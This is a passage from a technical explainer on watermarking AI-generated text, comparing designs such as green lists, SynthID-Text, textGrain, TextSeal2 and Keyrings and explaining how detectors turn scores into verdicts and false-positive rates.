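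Their own scheme, AliMark, again relies on each sentence's position, but tries to correct for edits that shift sentences. A secret sequence assigns eight bits to each sentence. The software generates up to 64 candidates for the next sentence and picks one whose embedding gives the right bits, or the closest match. The detector tries merging neighbouring sentences and splitting single ones to recover the original structure. It then looks for the best alignment with the secret sequence, allowing for missing and extra sentences. The table compares five sentence-level marks on text about books, at a false positive rate of 5%.

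| Mark | Detection before rewording | Detection after GPT-3.5 rewording |
|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 91.4% | 22.0% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.5% | 16.6% |
| SimMark | 91.0% | 18.2% |
| PMark | 97.0% | 33.0% |
| AliMark | 100% | 66.6% |

Alignment clearly helps, although a third of the reworded texts still escaped detection. It also takes a lot of computation, since AliMark's detection rate after rewording fell to 29.6% with eight candidates per sentence instead of 64. These results come from a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, so they are a better guide to how the schemes compare than to how well they would work in a commercial chatbot.

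The same repair would probably do much less for an odd-or-even rule. Rewording often preserves a sentence's meaning but not necessarily its number of words. One bit per sentence is also too little information to align sentences well. Li and colleagues found that AliMark did worse with two bits per sentence than with eight, because too many sentences looked alike. With a single bit, a detector that could freely skip and insert sentences would find a fairly good fit in almost any text, so it would need a higher threshold.

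In a design by Topkara and colleagues, a sentence carries the mark if it contains a word from a secret list. The detector gathers those sentences and checks whether they have some feature, such as a particular number of prepositions, more often than expected. Shuffling the sentences doesn't affect the result, because the method doesn't use a sentence's position or the sentence before it. However, the text has to be longer because only some sentences carry the mark. They tried this on Reuters news stories, but built only part of the system, with two ways of rewriting a sentence.

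### Acrostics

Acrostics are easier to align than odd-or-even patterns because a letter carries more information. Liu and colleagues drew their secret strings from 20 letters, which gives about 4.3 bits per sentence. Their detector finds the longest series of secret letters that appears in the right order, ignoring any extra sentences in between. It then shuffles the sentences' first letters 1,000 times to estimate how long a series would appear by chance.

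This method works well when sentences are added, but less well when the text is rewritten. After further training, Qwen3-14B wrote acrostics that the detector found 98.5% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1%. When another model paraphrased the text once, the detection rate fell to about 61% at the same false positive rate. Summarising the text and expanding it again nearly destroyed the mark. A marked text then scored higher than an unmarked one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

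*Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a weaker result for acrostics on their own. After paraphrasing that changed at least 10% of each text, the detection rate was 28.5% for a version of Llama, Meta's open model. Adding the acrostic to two marks in the choice of words raised the detection rate from 84.2% to 95.2%. A developer could therefore use a letter or counting rule as extra evidence, even if it was too weak to use alone.

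Acrostics are also easy to spot if they spell something. *Stylometric Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the idea with a letter that Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, sent to members of the State Assembly. An acrostic made of random letters is much harder to notice, but a reader who suspects one can remove it by changing the first word of each sentence.

### Marks in the spacing and a rule for word groups

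Researchers hid marks in the layout of documents long before chatbots. A 2003 method by Young-Won Kim, Kyung-Ae Moon and Il-Seok Oh forms a pattern from the widths of the spaces between words, according to Sciweavers' *text watermarking algorithm*, an index of research papers. Such a mark disappears when someone retypes the text or copies it without its formatting.

A more recent version does survive copying. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) describes Whitemark, which uses look-alike spaces. The detector counts these spaces, and one is enough to reveal the mark. Light editing leaves many in place, but find-and-replace removes them.

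The Markov Chain Lock, a 2026 design, combines counting with a secret grouping of words. In the recommended version, a key sorts the model's vocabulary into seven groups, numbered 0 to 6. After a token from group 0, the model may use only tokens from groups 1 and 2. After group 1 it may use only groups 2 and 3, and so on, returning to group 0 after group 6. The detector counts how many pairs of neighbouring tokens follow this rule. About two in seven (29%) should do so in unmarked text, and nearly all do in marked text.

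Its designers tested it on 173 prompts, with replies of up to 200 tokens. A threshold of 50% separated every marked text from every unmarked one. The mark also survives a fair amount of random editing. If someone replaces a share r of the tokens, both members of a pair survive with probability (1 − r)², and the other pairs fit by luck two times in seven. The expected score is therefore

(1 − r)² + [1 − (1 − r)²] × 2/7

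This is about 64% when r is 30%, and it falls to the 50% threshold when r is about 45%. In the test, the detector still found more than 96% of marked texts after 30% of the tokens had changed. The designers had not yet tested rewording by another AI model, a much more realistic attack.

This design lacks most of the advantages of a counting rule. The software has to block five of the seven groups at every step, so it needs control over how the model picks tokens. The text also became slightly less predictable to a language model, which suggests some loss in quality. Because the groups never change, a common pair such as "of the" either always fits the rule or never does, so the rule is easier to learn from a large collection of marked text.

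## Rules that steer the choice of words

Unlike the Markov Chain Lock, most marks in word choice set new preferences after every token, using numbers from a keyed function. Designs differ mainly in how much these numbers influence the choice. More influence makes the mark easier to detect, but it can also change which words the model prefers or make the model give every user the same answer to the same question.

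### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues, introduced the green list, a set of tokens that the model is made more likely to choose. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share of the tokens, γ, and a red list, which holds the rest. It adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual. Because the lists depend on the preceding token, a token that is green in one place may be red in another.

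Suppose a model is completing Raschka's weather sentence, "The weather today is cold and", and the list makes "overcast" and "cloudy" green. A bonus of 2 multiplies each green token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

| Word | List | Original probability | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | red | 50% | 15.5% |
| overcast | green | 30% | 68.5% |
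| gloomy | red | 15% | 4.6% |
| cloudy | green | 5% | 11.4% |

The bonus makes little difference when one token is far more likely than the rest. If a model is naming the capital of Germany and "Berlin" has a probability of 99.97%, that probability falls only to 99.8% even if "Berlin" is red and every alternative is green. A stricter version of the rule bans red tokens altogether. With half the vocabulary on each list, it would block "Berlin" about half the time.

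The detector rebuilds each list from the key and counts the green tokens. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. Unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that count. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5, z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries.

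Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives about three false positives in 100,000. Under the strict rule every token is green, so 16 tokens are enough to reach the threshold. The bonus version needs longer texts, especially if the wording is predictable.

The weak point of green lists is distortion, a change in the model's word preferences that remains even when averaged over many keys. Suppose one word has a probability of 70% and another 30%, and each key makes exactly one of them green. With a bonus of 2, the likelier word rises to 94.5% when it is green and falls to 24% when it is red. Its average is 59%, so the model uses its preferred word less often than the original 70%. This gives some support to ArentFox Schiff's worry about less precise synonyms, since words get the bonus regardless of their meaning.

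A smaller bonus causes less distortion but leaves a weaker mark. Two later designs apply the bonus more selectively. SWEET skips predictable tokens, and MorphMark adjusts the bonus according to how much probability the green words already have. Both still change the probabilities, as Sander, Chang and colleagues point out in *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a design from Meta.

### Keyed randomness

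Aaronson's method keeps the probabilities unchanged but replaces the random draw. For each candidate token, the keyed function turns the key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. The table uses made-up values of r for the weather sentence.

| Word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
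|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

"Cloudy" has the largest r, but its low probability counts against it, because the software raises 0.93 to the power of 20. "Overcast" wins.

Averaged over keys, each word wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. To see why, take a token with probability p and number r. A rival with probability q loses if its own number is below r^(q/p). Since the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability r^(q/p). The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so all of them lose with probability r^((1−p)/p). Averaging over every possible r gives

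∫₀¹ r^((1−p)/p) dr = 1 / ((1−p)/p + 1) = p

A mark with this property is distortion-free.

The detector recomputes r for each token that appears and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1. "Overcast" contributes 1.66. In unmarked text the average contribution is 1, because the writer's choice doesn't depend on r. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. If the model was choosing between two equally likely words, the average rises to 1.5, and if it was choosing among four, to about 2.08. If only one word was possible, the average stays at 1.

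Suppose a text contains 100 choices between two equally likely words. The expected score is 150 if the text is marked and 100 if it is not, with a standard deviation of 10 in the unmarked case. The gap is large, but most real tokens are more predictable. Sander and colleagues prove that each bit of entropy raises the expected score by at least about 0.45. The weather sentence, with 1.65 bits, therefore adds at least 0.74, while the sentence about Germany adds almost nothing.

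The weakness of this method is that two users who send the same prompt get the same text. The model starts with the same probabilities and the keyed function returns the same numbers, so the first token is the same. Each later step then starts from identical text and also gives the same result. Anthropic compares keyed randomness to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look random, but two games that start at the same digit have the same rolls. A class of students who pasted the same exam question into such a chatbot could all get the same essay, and asking for another version would not help.

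The same problem can arise within one answer. If a short run of words recurs, the keyed function returns the same numbers, and the model may get stuck in a loop. Meta tested a mark that uses the last three tokens. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of positions in long reasoning about everyday questions repeated an earlier three-token run, compared with 34% in reasoning about programming problems. The usual remedy is to switch to ordinary random numbers whenever a run recurs. This keeps the probabilities of each word and of the whole answer correct, averaged over keys.

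"Distortion-free" therefore means only that the word probabilities are preserved on average over all possible keys, but a developer may use one key for a long time. With that key and a given context, Aaronson's method always chooses the same word. Some effect of this kind is unavoidable. *SimpleMark* (2026) proves that if the probabilities stayed the same for every possible value of the hidden signal, the text would carry no signal.

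### The knockout in SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text keeps the choice of words partly random. The software draws several candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every word a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and the software breaks ties at random.

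Suppose the four candidates for the weather sentence are "gray", "overcast", "gray" and "gloomy". In the first round, "overcast" and "gloomy" score 1 and "gray" scores 0. "Overcast" beats the first "gray", and "gloomy" beats the second. In the second round, which uses new scores, "overcast" scores 1 and "gloomy" scores 0, so the model writes "overcast".

If another user sends the same prompt, the model may draw different candidates, even though the scores are the same. If all four candidates are "gray", then "gray" wins whatever its scores. The model can therefore still give different answers to the same question.

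The software can also calculate each round's effect without holding any matches. A round multiplies a word's probability by 1 + s − G, where s is the word's score and G is the total probability of all words that score 1. The next table assumes that "cloudy" scores 0 in both rounds and "gray" scores 1 in the second.

| Word | Original probability | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
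| gray | 50% | 27.5% | 34.7% |
| overcast | 30% | 46.5% | 58.6% |
| gloomy | 15% | 23.3% | 6.0% |
| cloudy | 5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

This key nearly doubles the probability of "overcast", but other keys reduce it. Over all keys, s and G both average one half, so the multiplier averages one and the mark is distortion-free. The shortcut also makes long knockouts practical. Without it, the number of candidates would double with each added round, and thirty rounds would need more than a billion.

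The detector looks up each word's scores. These scores average one half in unmarked text and more in marked text. Extra rounds strengthen the mark but reduce variety in the choice of words. For example, if two words are equally likely, one round that favours the first raises its probability from 50% to 75%, and a second such round raises it to 94%.

Many matches leave no evidence, because the key does not affect the result when both candidates are the same word or have the same score. Each round also adds some computation. Sander and colleagues found in their tests that the sampling step in their own design was three times faster than SynthID-Text's, but even a slow sampling step takes little time compared with running the model.

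In a 2024 trial with about 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no statistically significant difference between users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses. But ratings of single answers can't show whether watermarking makes answers to the same question more alike.

Anthropic's explanation of Claude's mark, a version of SynthID-Text, does not give the number of rounds. That number would help outsiders judge how much the mark reduces the variety of Claude's text.

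### textGrain and the entropy budget

Several designs published in 2026 are meant to keep answers varied while leaving a strong mark. OpenAI's textGrain does this by limiting how much of each token's entropy the key may remove.

Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea with a simplified example in an interview with *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). A sentence about the weather could continue with "warm" or "cold", each with a probability of 50%. Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so both words remain possible with any one key. The average over all keys is still 50%, which makes the mark distortion-free.

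The key cuts the entropy of the choice from one bit to 0.88 bits, or by about 12%. To cut it by half, the key would have to make the split about 89/11. Aaronson's method removes all the entropy, because it makes one word certain.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so textGrain works with groups. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure:

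1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks. The software adds up the probabilities of the tokens in each block.
2. The keyed function fills a table with random scores. The table has one row for each block and a number of columns, and the key selects one column.
3. The software works out how likely each block should be in each column. It favours blocks with high scores but has to stay within the entropy budget, and each block's average probability across the columns must equal its original probability.
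4. Using ordinary random numbers, the software draws a block according to the selected column. It then draws a token from that block in proportion to the original probabilities.

The third step is a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics. The detector rebuilds the table, looks up the score for each token's block in the selected column, and checks whether the scores are unusually high.

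The developer can set the loss of variety directly, which is an advantage over SynthID-Text, where the developer chooses a number of rounds and measures the result. The right budget still depends on the language. Li said settings tuned for English need adjusting for Chinese because the vocabulary and habits of expression differ.

The optimal transport step took 1–3 milliseconds per token in Meta's own version of textGrain, or 0.2–0.4 milliseconds in a simplified one. This slows generation because the step must run after the model produces its probabilities for one token and before it starts on the next.

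textGrain also has a theoretical weakness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study texts whose wording was predictable to begin with and in which editing has removed most of the marked tokens. As the text's length n grows, the share of surviving marked tokens shrinks like n^(−a), and the combined probability of all the words except the likeliest shrinks like n^(−b). A detector can find Aaronson's mark in a long enough text if 2a + b is less than 1. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, a + b must be less than ½, which is stricter whenever b is above zero.

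For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, Aaronson's mark is detectable but textGrain's is not. In a text of 10,000 tokens, those values would mean that about 16% of the tokens survive and the leading word has a probability of about 97.5%. The result concerns texts that grow without limit, so it doesn't give a detection rate at that length. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a design that removes the same amount of entropy and is detectable in a case where textGrain is not, so keeping some ordinary randomness isn't necessarily a mistake. They attribute textGrain's weakness to its limited number of columns, and using more columns for longer texts reduces the problem.

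### TextSeal2 and the mixing of random numbers

The first version of Meta's TextSeal used two keys to keep answers varied. For each token, the software chose one of the keys at random and applied Aaronson's rule. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it averages the scores from both.

Averaging the scores from the two keys wastes much of the evidence. For a choice between two equally likely words, the correct key gives an average score of 1.5 and the other key gives 1, the same as unmarked text, so the combined score is 1.25. Averaging halves the excess over unmarked text, from 0.5 to 0.25, but reduces the random scatter only by a factor of 1.4. The detector therefore needs about twice as many tokens to reach the same level of confidence.

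TextSeal2 uses every key for every token and gets its variety from ordinary random numbers, which the software discards afterwards. It first converts each token's keyed number r into a value G on the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If there are two keys, it adds their values and divides by √2, which gives a single value on the same curve. It then mixes this with a private random value N:

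mixed value = ρG + √(1 − ρ²) N

Finally, it converts the mixed value back into a number between 0 and 1 and applies Aaronson's rule. The weights keep the mixed value on the same bell curve, so the mark remains distortion-free for any value of ρ. This way of mixing comes from AutoMark, a 2026 design by Thibaud Gloaguen, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev.

Suppose a word has a keyed value of 1.5, which corresponds to an r of 0.93, and ρ is 0.8. If the private value is −0.5, the mixed value is 0.9 and the word enters the contest with 0.82. If the next user's private value is 1, the mixed value is 1.8 and the word enters with 0.96. The key still gives the word an advantage, but the word doesn't always win.

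There is no mark when ρ is 0, and the key fully determines each token when ρ is 1. Sander and colleagues found that settings of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of a token's entropy. These percentages hold for quite different sets of word probabilities, so a single setting has nearly the same effect as textGrain's budget without the optimal transport step.

### Why evidence costs entropy

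*TextSeal2* also proves that a distortion-free mark can't yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. Evidence here means the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability in marked text to its probability in unmarked text.

Li's example shows how this works. In marked text, the word that the key favours appears 70% of the time. In unmarked text it appears 50% of the time, because the writer has no access to the key. The average evidence per word is

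0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits

This equals the entropy that the key removed. A detector can reach the limit in this simple case because it uses everything the key reveals about both words. In TextSeal2, the detector uses only the keyed value of the word that appeared, so it falls slightly short of the limit.

This limit makes short texts hard to identify. With ten bits of evidence, a text is about 1,000 times as likely to be produced with the mark as without it, and unmarked text reaches that ratio at most once in 1,000 tries. At 0.12 bits per word, ten bits take about 84 open choices on average. If the key settled every choice, ten choices would be enough. Real texts have to be longer in both cases because predictable words add almost no evidence.

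A cleverer formula can't overcome the limit. The options are to remove more entropy, waste less of the evidence or test longer texts. On 5,169 sets of word probabilities from a real model, TextSeal2's mixing averaged 97% of the best possible signal for a weak mark, so a more elaborate calculation at each token would gain little.

*TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the mark to pairs of neighbouring tokens rather than to single tokens. Each choice then uses the combined entropy of both tokens, and the number of possible outcomes rises from the size of the vocabulary to its square. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that this improves detection of three existing distortion-free marks, and their theory predicts an advantage when the text is predictable.

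### Keyrings

Mistral's Keyrings restores variety by changing keys between requests. The company holds several secret sets of keys, called keyrings. For each request, the software picks one keyring at random and uses it to generate the answer with Aaronson's rule. The user can't see which one it picked.

In the simplest version, each keyring has one key. The same prompt then gives the same answer only when two requests use the same keyring. This happens 25% of the time with four keyrings and about 1.6% with 64. Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings, with up to eight keys in each.

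The weakness is that each extra keyring adds another chance of a false match, which the detector has to allow for. A simple correction for 64 keyrings is to make the threshold for each one 64 times as strict, which takes six more bits of evidence (2⁶ = 64). The six bits are the same however long the text is, so they matter most for short texts. Private randomness, by contrast, weakens the evidence from every token. Mistral also offers a version that combines the two methods, with a small amount of AutoMark's mixing.

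### How the designs compare

A mark can easily score well on detection if it is allowed to remove nearly all variety from the text, so a fair comparison sets each design to the same loss of variety before measuring detection. Meta and Mistral both measure this loss with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the wording of different answers to the same question overlaps. A higher score means less variety.

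Mistral compared the designs at settings that worsened Self-BLEU by 3.3 points relative to unmarked text. On 256-token outputs, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%, its two versions of Keyrings had detection rates of 91–95%, higher than those of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, may explain some of the lead, because it finds more marked texts than Meta's does in the same set of TextSeal outputs. But Keyrings also beat TextSeal2 when Mistral used TextOrca for both.

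Meta's comparison includes speculative decoding, which matters in commercial use because many developers rely on it to save time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to some point and replaces the next one with a token from the large model. In Meta's test, the last token of each round made up 37% of the text. Earlier marks often use a different key for the replacement tokens, which weakens the overall signal.

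TextSeal2 avoids this by treating Aaronson's rule as a race. Each word has a lane of random length, −ln r, and moves along it at a speed equal to its probability. The first word to finish is written. If the large model rejects the draft, a second race starts from the positions the other words had reached. Their remaining distances have the same distribution as the original lengths, so the second race gives the correct probabilities while using the same keys.

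The table shows Meta's detection rates for 200-token answers to everyday questions, at equal variety and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Design | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The differences between the top four are within the margin of error in ordinary generation but are clear with speculative decoding. OpenAI's own way of combining speculative decoding with textGrain raised the detection rate to 84% in Meta's test, but the large model then accepted fewer drafts, so each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

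The type of text affects detection as much as the design does. With ordinary generation, TextSeal2's detection rate was 55% for 256-token answers to programming problems. With speculative decoding, it was only 41% for competition mathematics, even after 2,048 tokens.

Meta wrote its own version of textGrain because OpenAI had not published the code, so ChatGPT's settings may differ from those Meta used. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including Google's. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI therefore each report that their own design does at least as well as competing designs. The newer designs probably perform similarly in ordinary generation, and how a developer runs its model may matter more than which design it picks.

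### Whether marks make the writing worse

The technology writer John Gruber argues that it is "unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues (quoted in Keyvan, 2026, *AI text watermarking and quality loss*). His critics questioned how anyone would measure such a loss.

The objection has some force against green lists, which push the model towards words it would otherwise be less likely to choose, but it is much weaker against a distortion-free mark. A reader without the key has no reason to expect worse wording in a single answer, because that answer was as likely to appear as it would have been without the mark. Some keys lead to a less apt word at a given point, but ordinary random sampling does so equally often.

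Tests by the developers are consistent with the theory. Meta ran 6,000 side-by-side comparisons of text with and without the first TextSeal mark, in five languages, and people saw no difference in quality. The model also stayed about as accurate on 12 benchmarks. OpenAI reported no practically meaningful loss when it tested textGrain with its Astra model, according to Li's interview, and Mistral found no significant difference on its own quality tests.

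These guarantees depend on correct software. *TextSeal2* gives an example with three possible words in which the second race mistakenly uses the full lanes instead of the distances left to run. As a result, one replacement word appears 88% of the time instead of the correct 75%. Readers would be unlikely to notice this kind of error, but a statistical test over many tokens can reveal it.

The more realistic concern is that the rules reduce variety. This affects people who ask for many answers to one prompt, such as a novelist who wants ten different opening lines or a shop that wants 500 product descriptions. Each answer may be as good as before, but the set may be more repetitive. Mistral's 3.3 points measure this kind of loss, which someone reading only one answer would not see.

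## How a detector decides, and what its verdict means

Detectors for green lists, SynthID-Text and textGrain use different scoring formulas but the same kind of statistical test. Each detector scores a text, works out how often unmarked text would score at least as high, and reports a mark if that is rare enough.

### From a score to a verdict

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the test with a 55-word paragraph. Eight of its words have easy substitutes, such as "solid" for "strong". For each of the eight, the secret key makes some of the possible words count as matches. Seven of the eight words match in a marked version of the paragraph, compared with four in an ordinary version.

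If each word in unmarked text has a 50% chance of matching, the probability of seven or more matches in eight words is (8 + 1)/2⁸, or 3.5%. This is the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% reports a mark only if the p-value is 1% or less. Seven matches are therefore not enough, but eight would be, with a p-value of 0.4%.

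Real detectors add up a score for every token. Chen and colleagues give a general version of the green-list formula:

z = (S − μT) / (σ√T)

S is the total score and T is the number of tokens. μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of one token's score in unmarked text. z is the number of standard deviations by which the total score is above the average for unmarked text. In a long text, a z of 2.33 corresponds to a p-value of 1%, and a z of 3.09 to 0.1%.

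The p-value is correct only if it is based on how unmarked text actually scores. Researchers can often work this out from theory, because the keyed numbers are unrelated to anything a writer without the key would do. But one of Chen and colleagues' detectors tries many ways of pairing up the tokens in an edited text and keeps the best score. This raises the scores of unmarked text too, so they set that detector's threshold by running it on real unmarked text.

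### Why length helps and forced words do not

Suppose longer texts have as many swappable words as Every's paragraph, in proportion to their length, and about seven in eight still match.

| Length | Swappable words | Matches | Chance of as many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 words | 8 | 7 | 1 in 28 |
| 150 words | 22 | 19 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 300 words | 44 | 38 | 1 in 2.1 million |

As a marked text gets longer, its match rate hardly changes, but luck becomes a much less plausible explanation for it. Doubling the length doubles the expected number of extra matches compared with unmarked text, while the random scatter grows only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The average z-score therefore grows by a factor of about 1.4.

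A real detector usually can't achieve these odds, because it has no list of the swappable words. It also has to score the other 256 words in the 300-word text, about half of which match by chance. The total is then about 166 matches out of 300, which unmarked text would reach about 4% of the time.

When the next word is nearly forced, as at the end of a formula, its score depends almost entirely on chance. Chen and colleagues prove that under a distortion-free mark, a token's average score, measured in standard deviations, can't exceed the sum of √(p(1 − p)) over all the possible tokens, where p is each token's probability. If only one token is possible, the limit is zero. The table applies this limit to a choice between two words and shows the minimum number of such choices needed for a marked text to average a z of 4.

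| Probabilities of the two words | Limit per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 16 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.60 | 45 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.20 | about 400 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.06 | about 4,000 |

A page of code can therefore contain less evidence than a short paragraph of prose, because much of the code consists of brackets, keywords and variable names that the programmer has already chosen. A list of names and dates has the same problem.

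A better detector can recover some of the evidence. Sander and colleagues describe an option in Meta's detector that runs another language model over the text to estimate how much choice there was at each token, and gives less weight to tokens where there was little. Mistral's TextOrca also weights tokens by probability. Its p-values are conservative, meaning that if they are wrong, they are too high and understate the evidence for a watermark.

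OpenAI could probably improve its detector without changing the mark. textGrain's method adds up the scores. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that when a fixed share of a text remains marked, this method's rate of missed marks falls more slowly than it could as texts get longer. They propose a test that uses the same scores and makes that rate fall as fast as possible.

### How often OpenAI's detector finds the mark

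Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector found textGrain's mark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (about 300 words). The target false positive rate was 1%.

Doubling the length helps a little less than the formula for z predicts. If all the passages offered the same amount of choice, a detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens would correspond to an average z of about 3.2. The average would rise to 4.5 at 400 tokens, and the detector would find about 98% of marked passages. The lower figure of 95% suggests that some passages offer much less choice than others, even within one subject.

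The p-values also varied widely in Chen and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text on a small Llama model. Half of the marked texts had a p-value of about 0.001% or lower, which is very strong evidence of the mark, but 28% had a p-value above 0.1%.

OpenAI says only that detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". The drop could be large, since Meta's detector found Meta's own mark in just 41% of long answers to competition problems. Even the psychology figures come from unedited passages, which are easier to detect. OpenAI warns that such results do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

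### Repeated phrases

The formula for z assumes that the scores are independent. Repetition breaks this assumption because the keyed function returns the same number whenever the key and the preceding tokens are the same, so a phrase that scores well by chance the first time will score well every time it is repeated.

Suppose an unmarked text has 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance of matching. It will have 63 or more matches about 0.6% of the time, so 63 is a reasonable threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. But if one token appears ten times after the same words, as in a list whose entries all start the same way, the ten copies either all match or all fail to match. Half the time they add ten matches, and the other 90 tokens need only 53 to reach the threshold. The false positive rate rises to nearly 3%.

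Sander and colleagues avoid this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once. This leaves less text to test, especially in code, which is very repetitive.

Discarding duplicates within a text does not help when many texts share a passage. If 30 students quote the same long paragraph and that paragraph happens to score high, it raises the scores of all 30 essays. A teacher can reduce this risk by removing quotations and any wording copied from the question before running the test.

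### How many flagged texts are really marked

The share of flagged texts that carry a mark depends on how common marked texts are among those tested, so a false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flagged texts are marked. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays with a detector that flags 80% of marked texts and 1% of unmarked ones.

| Marked essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
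|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | about 10 | 45% |

The detector is the same in both rows. When only ten essays are marked, there are 990 unmarked ones that could trigger a false alarm, and 1% of them is more than the eight correct flags. In general, if a share b of the texts is marked, the detection rate is D and the false positive rate is F, the share of flags that are correct is

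Db / (Db + F(1 − b))

Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education. That seems right if a flag alone can lead to a penalty. At that rate, in a class of 30 students who all wrote their own essays, the detector has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of them.

A stricter threshold makes false accusations much rarer, but it also misses more marked text. In Chen and colleagues' test, SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 72% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If ten of 1,000 essays were marked, a detector with those rates would flag about seven correctly and one wrongly. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the detection rate was 50%, so the detector would flag about five correctly and almost certainly make no false accusations. A university that wants to punish individuals should probably accept missing half of the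 marked essays. A researcher estimating how much AI text is in circulation can use a looser threshold and correct for the expected errors.

OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark, so users can't distinguish a text that barely passes the threshold from one that far exceeds it. Brookings recommends that detection tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. But a detector can't calculate the probability that a text is marked without an estimate of how common marked texts are, and that frequency differs between a school and a spam filter. Reporting the p-value would be more practical, provided that users don't mistake a p-value of 1% for 99% certainty that the text is marked.

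### Running several detectors

Each detector finds only its own developer's mark, so someone with an unfamiliar text may want to try several. This adds to the false alarms. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked text is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If ten of 1,000 essays are marked, the five detectors together would correctly flag about eight essays and wrongly flag about 49, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. There would be fewer false alarms if the detectors tended to make mistakes on the same texts, but a user can't assume they do.

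Setting each detector's false-positive rate to 0.2% would bring the combined rate back to about 1%, but the detectors would miss more marked texts. The same correction is needed when someone tests parts of a text separately. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate is run on each of an unmarked essay's 20 paragraphs, the chance of at least one flag is 18%.

### What a finding supports

A correct finding suggests that the developer's model chose many of the words. It does not show who had the ideas, did the research or wrote the first draft. Anthropic says a detected mark is a sign that Claude may have processed the text, and that the ideas, data and even the wording may have come from elsewhere.

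Finding a mark, or not finding one, also doesn't show whether a text is accurate. The key influences the choice between "solid" and "strong" whether or not the sentence is true.

It is less clear whether the score can show how much of a text came from a model. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) suggests that people might use the strength of Claude's mark to infer how much Claude contributed. But Xiang Li, who helped develop textGrain, told 樊 that a mark can't show how much of a text is human writing and how much is AI writing.

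Li is right about single texts, because the score depends on both how many words the model chose and how freely it could choose them. A psychology essay in which the model chose half the words could score the same as an algebra essay in which it chose all of them. The score might still help estimate an average across many texts of the same kind.

A positive result does not show whether the model wrote the text or edited it. This difference matters most to people who use AI to help with their own work. Three common uses leave quite different amounts of evidence.

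Text that a model has only proofread carries very little of the mark, because the model copies nearly all of the words. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's 80% figure, if ChatGPT freely chose one token in ten of a 400-token essay, the detector would find the mark about 3% of the time, not much more than the 1% of the time it wrongly flags unmarked text.

When the model edits heavily, it chooses more of the tokens. If it chose half of them, the same calculation gives a detection rate of about 47%. At that rate, two students who asked for the same kind of help could easily get different results, and the flagged student might not have relied on the model more than the other.

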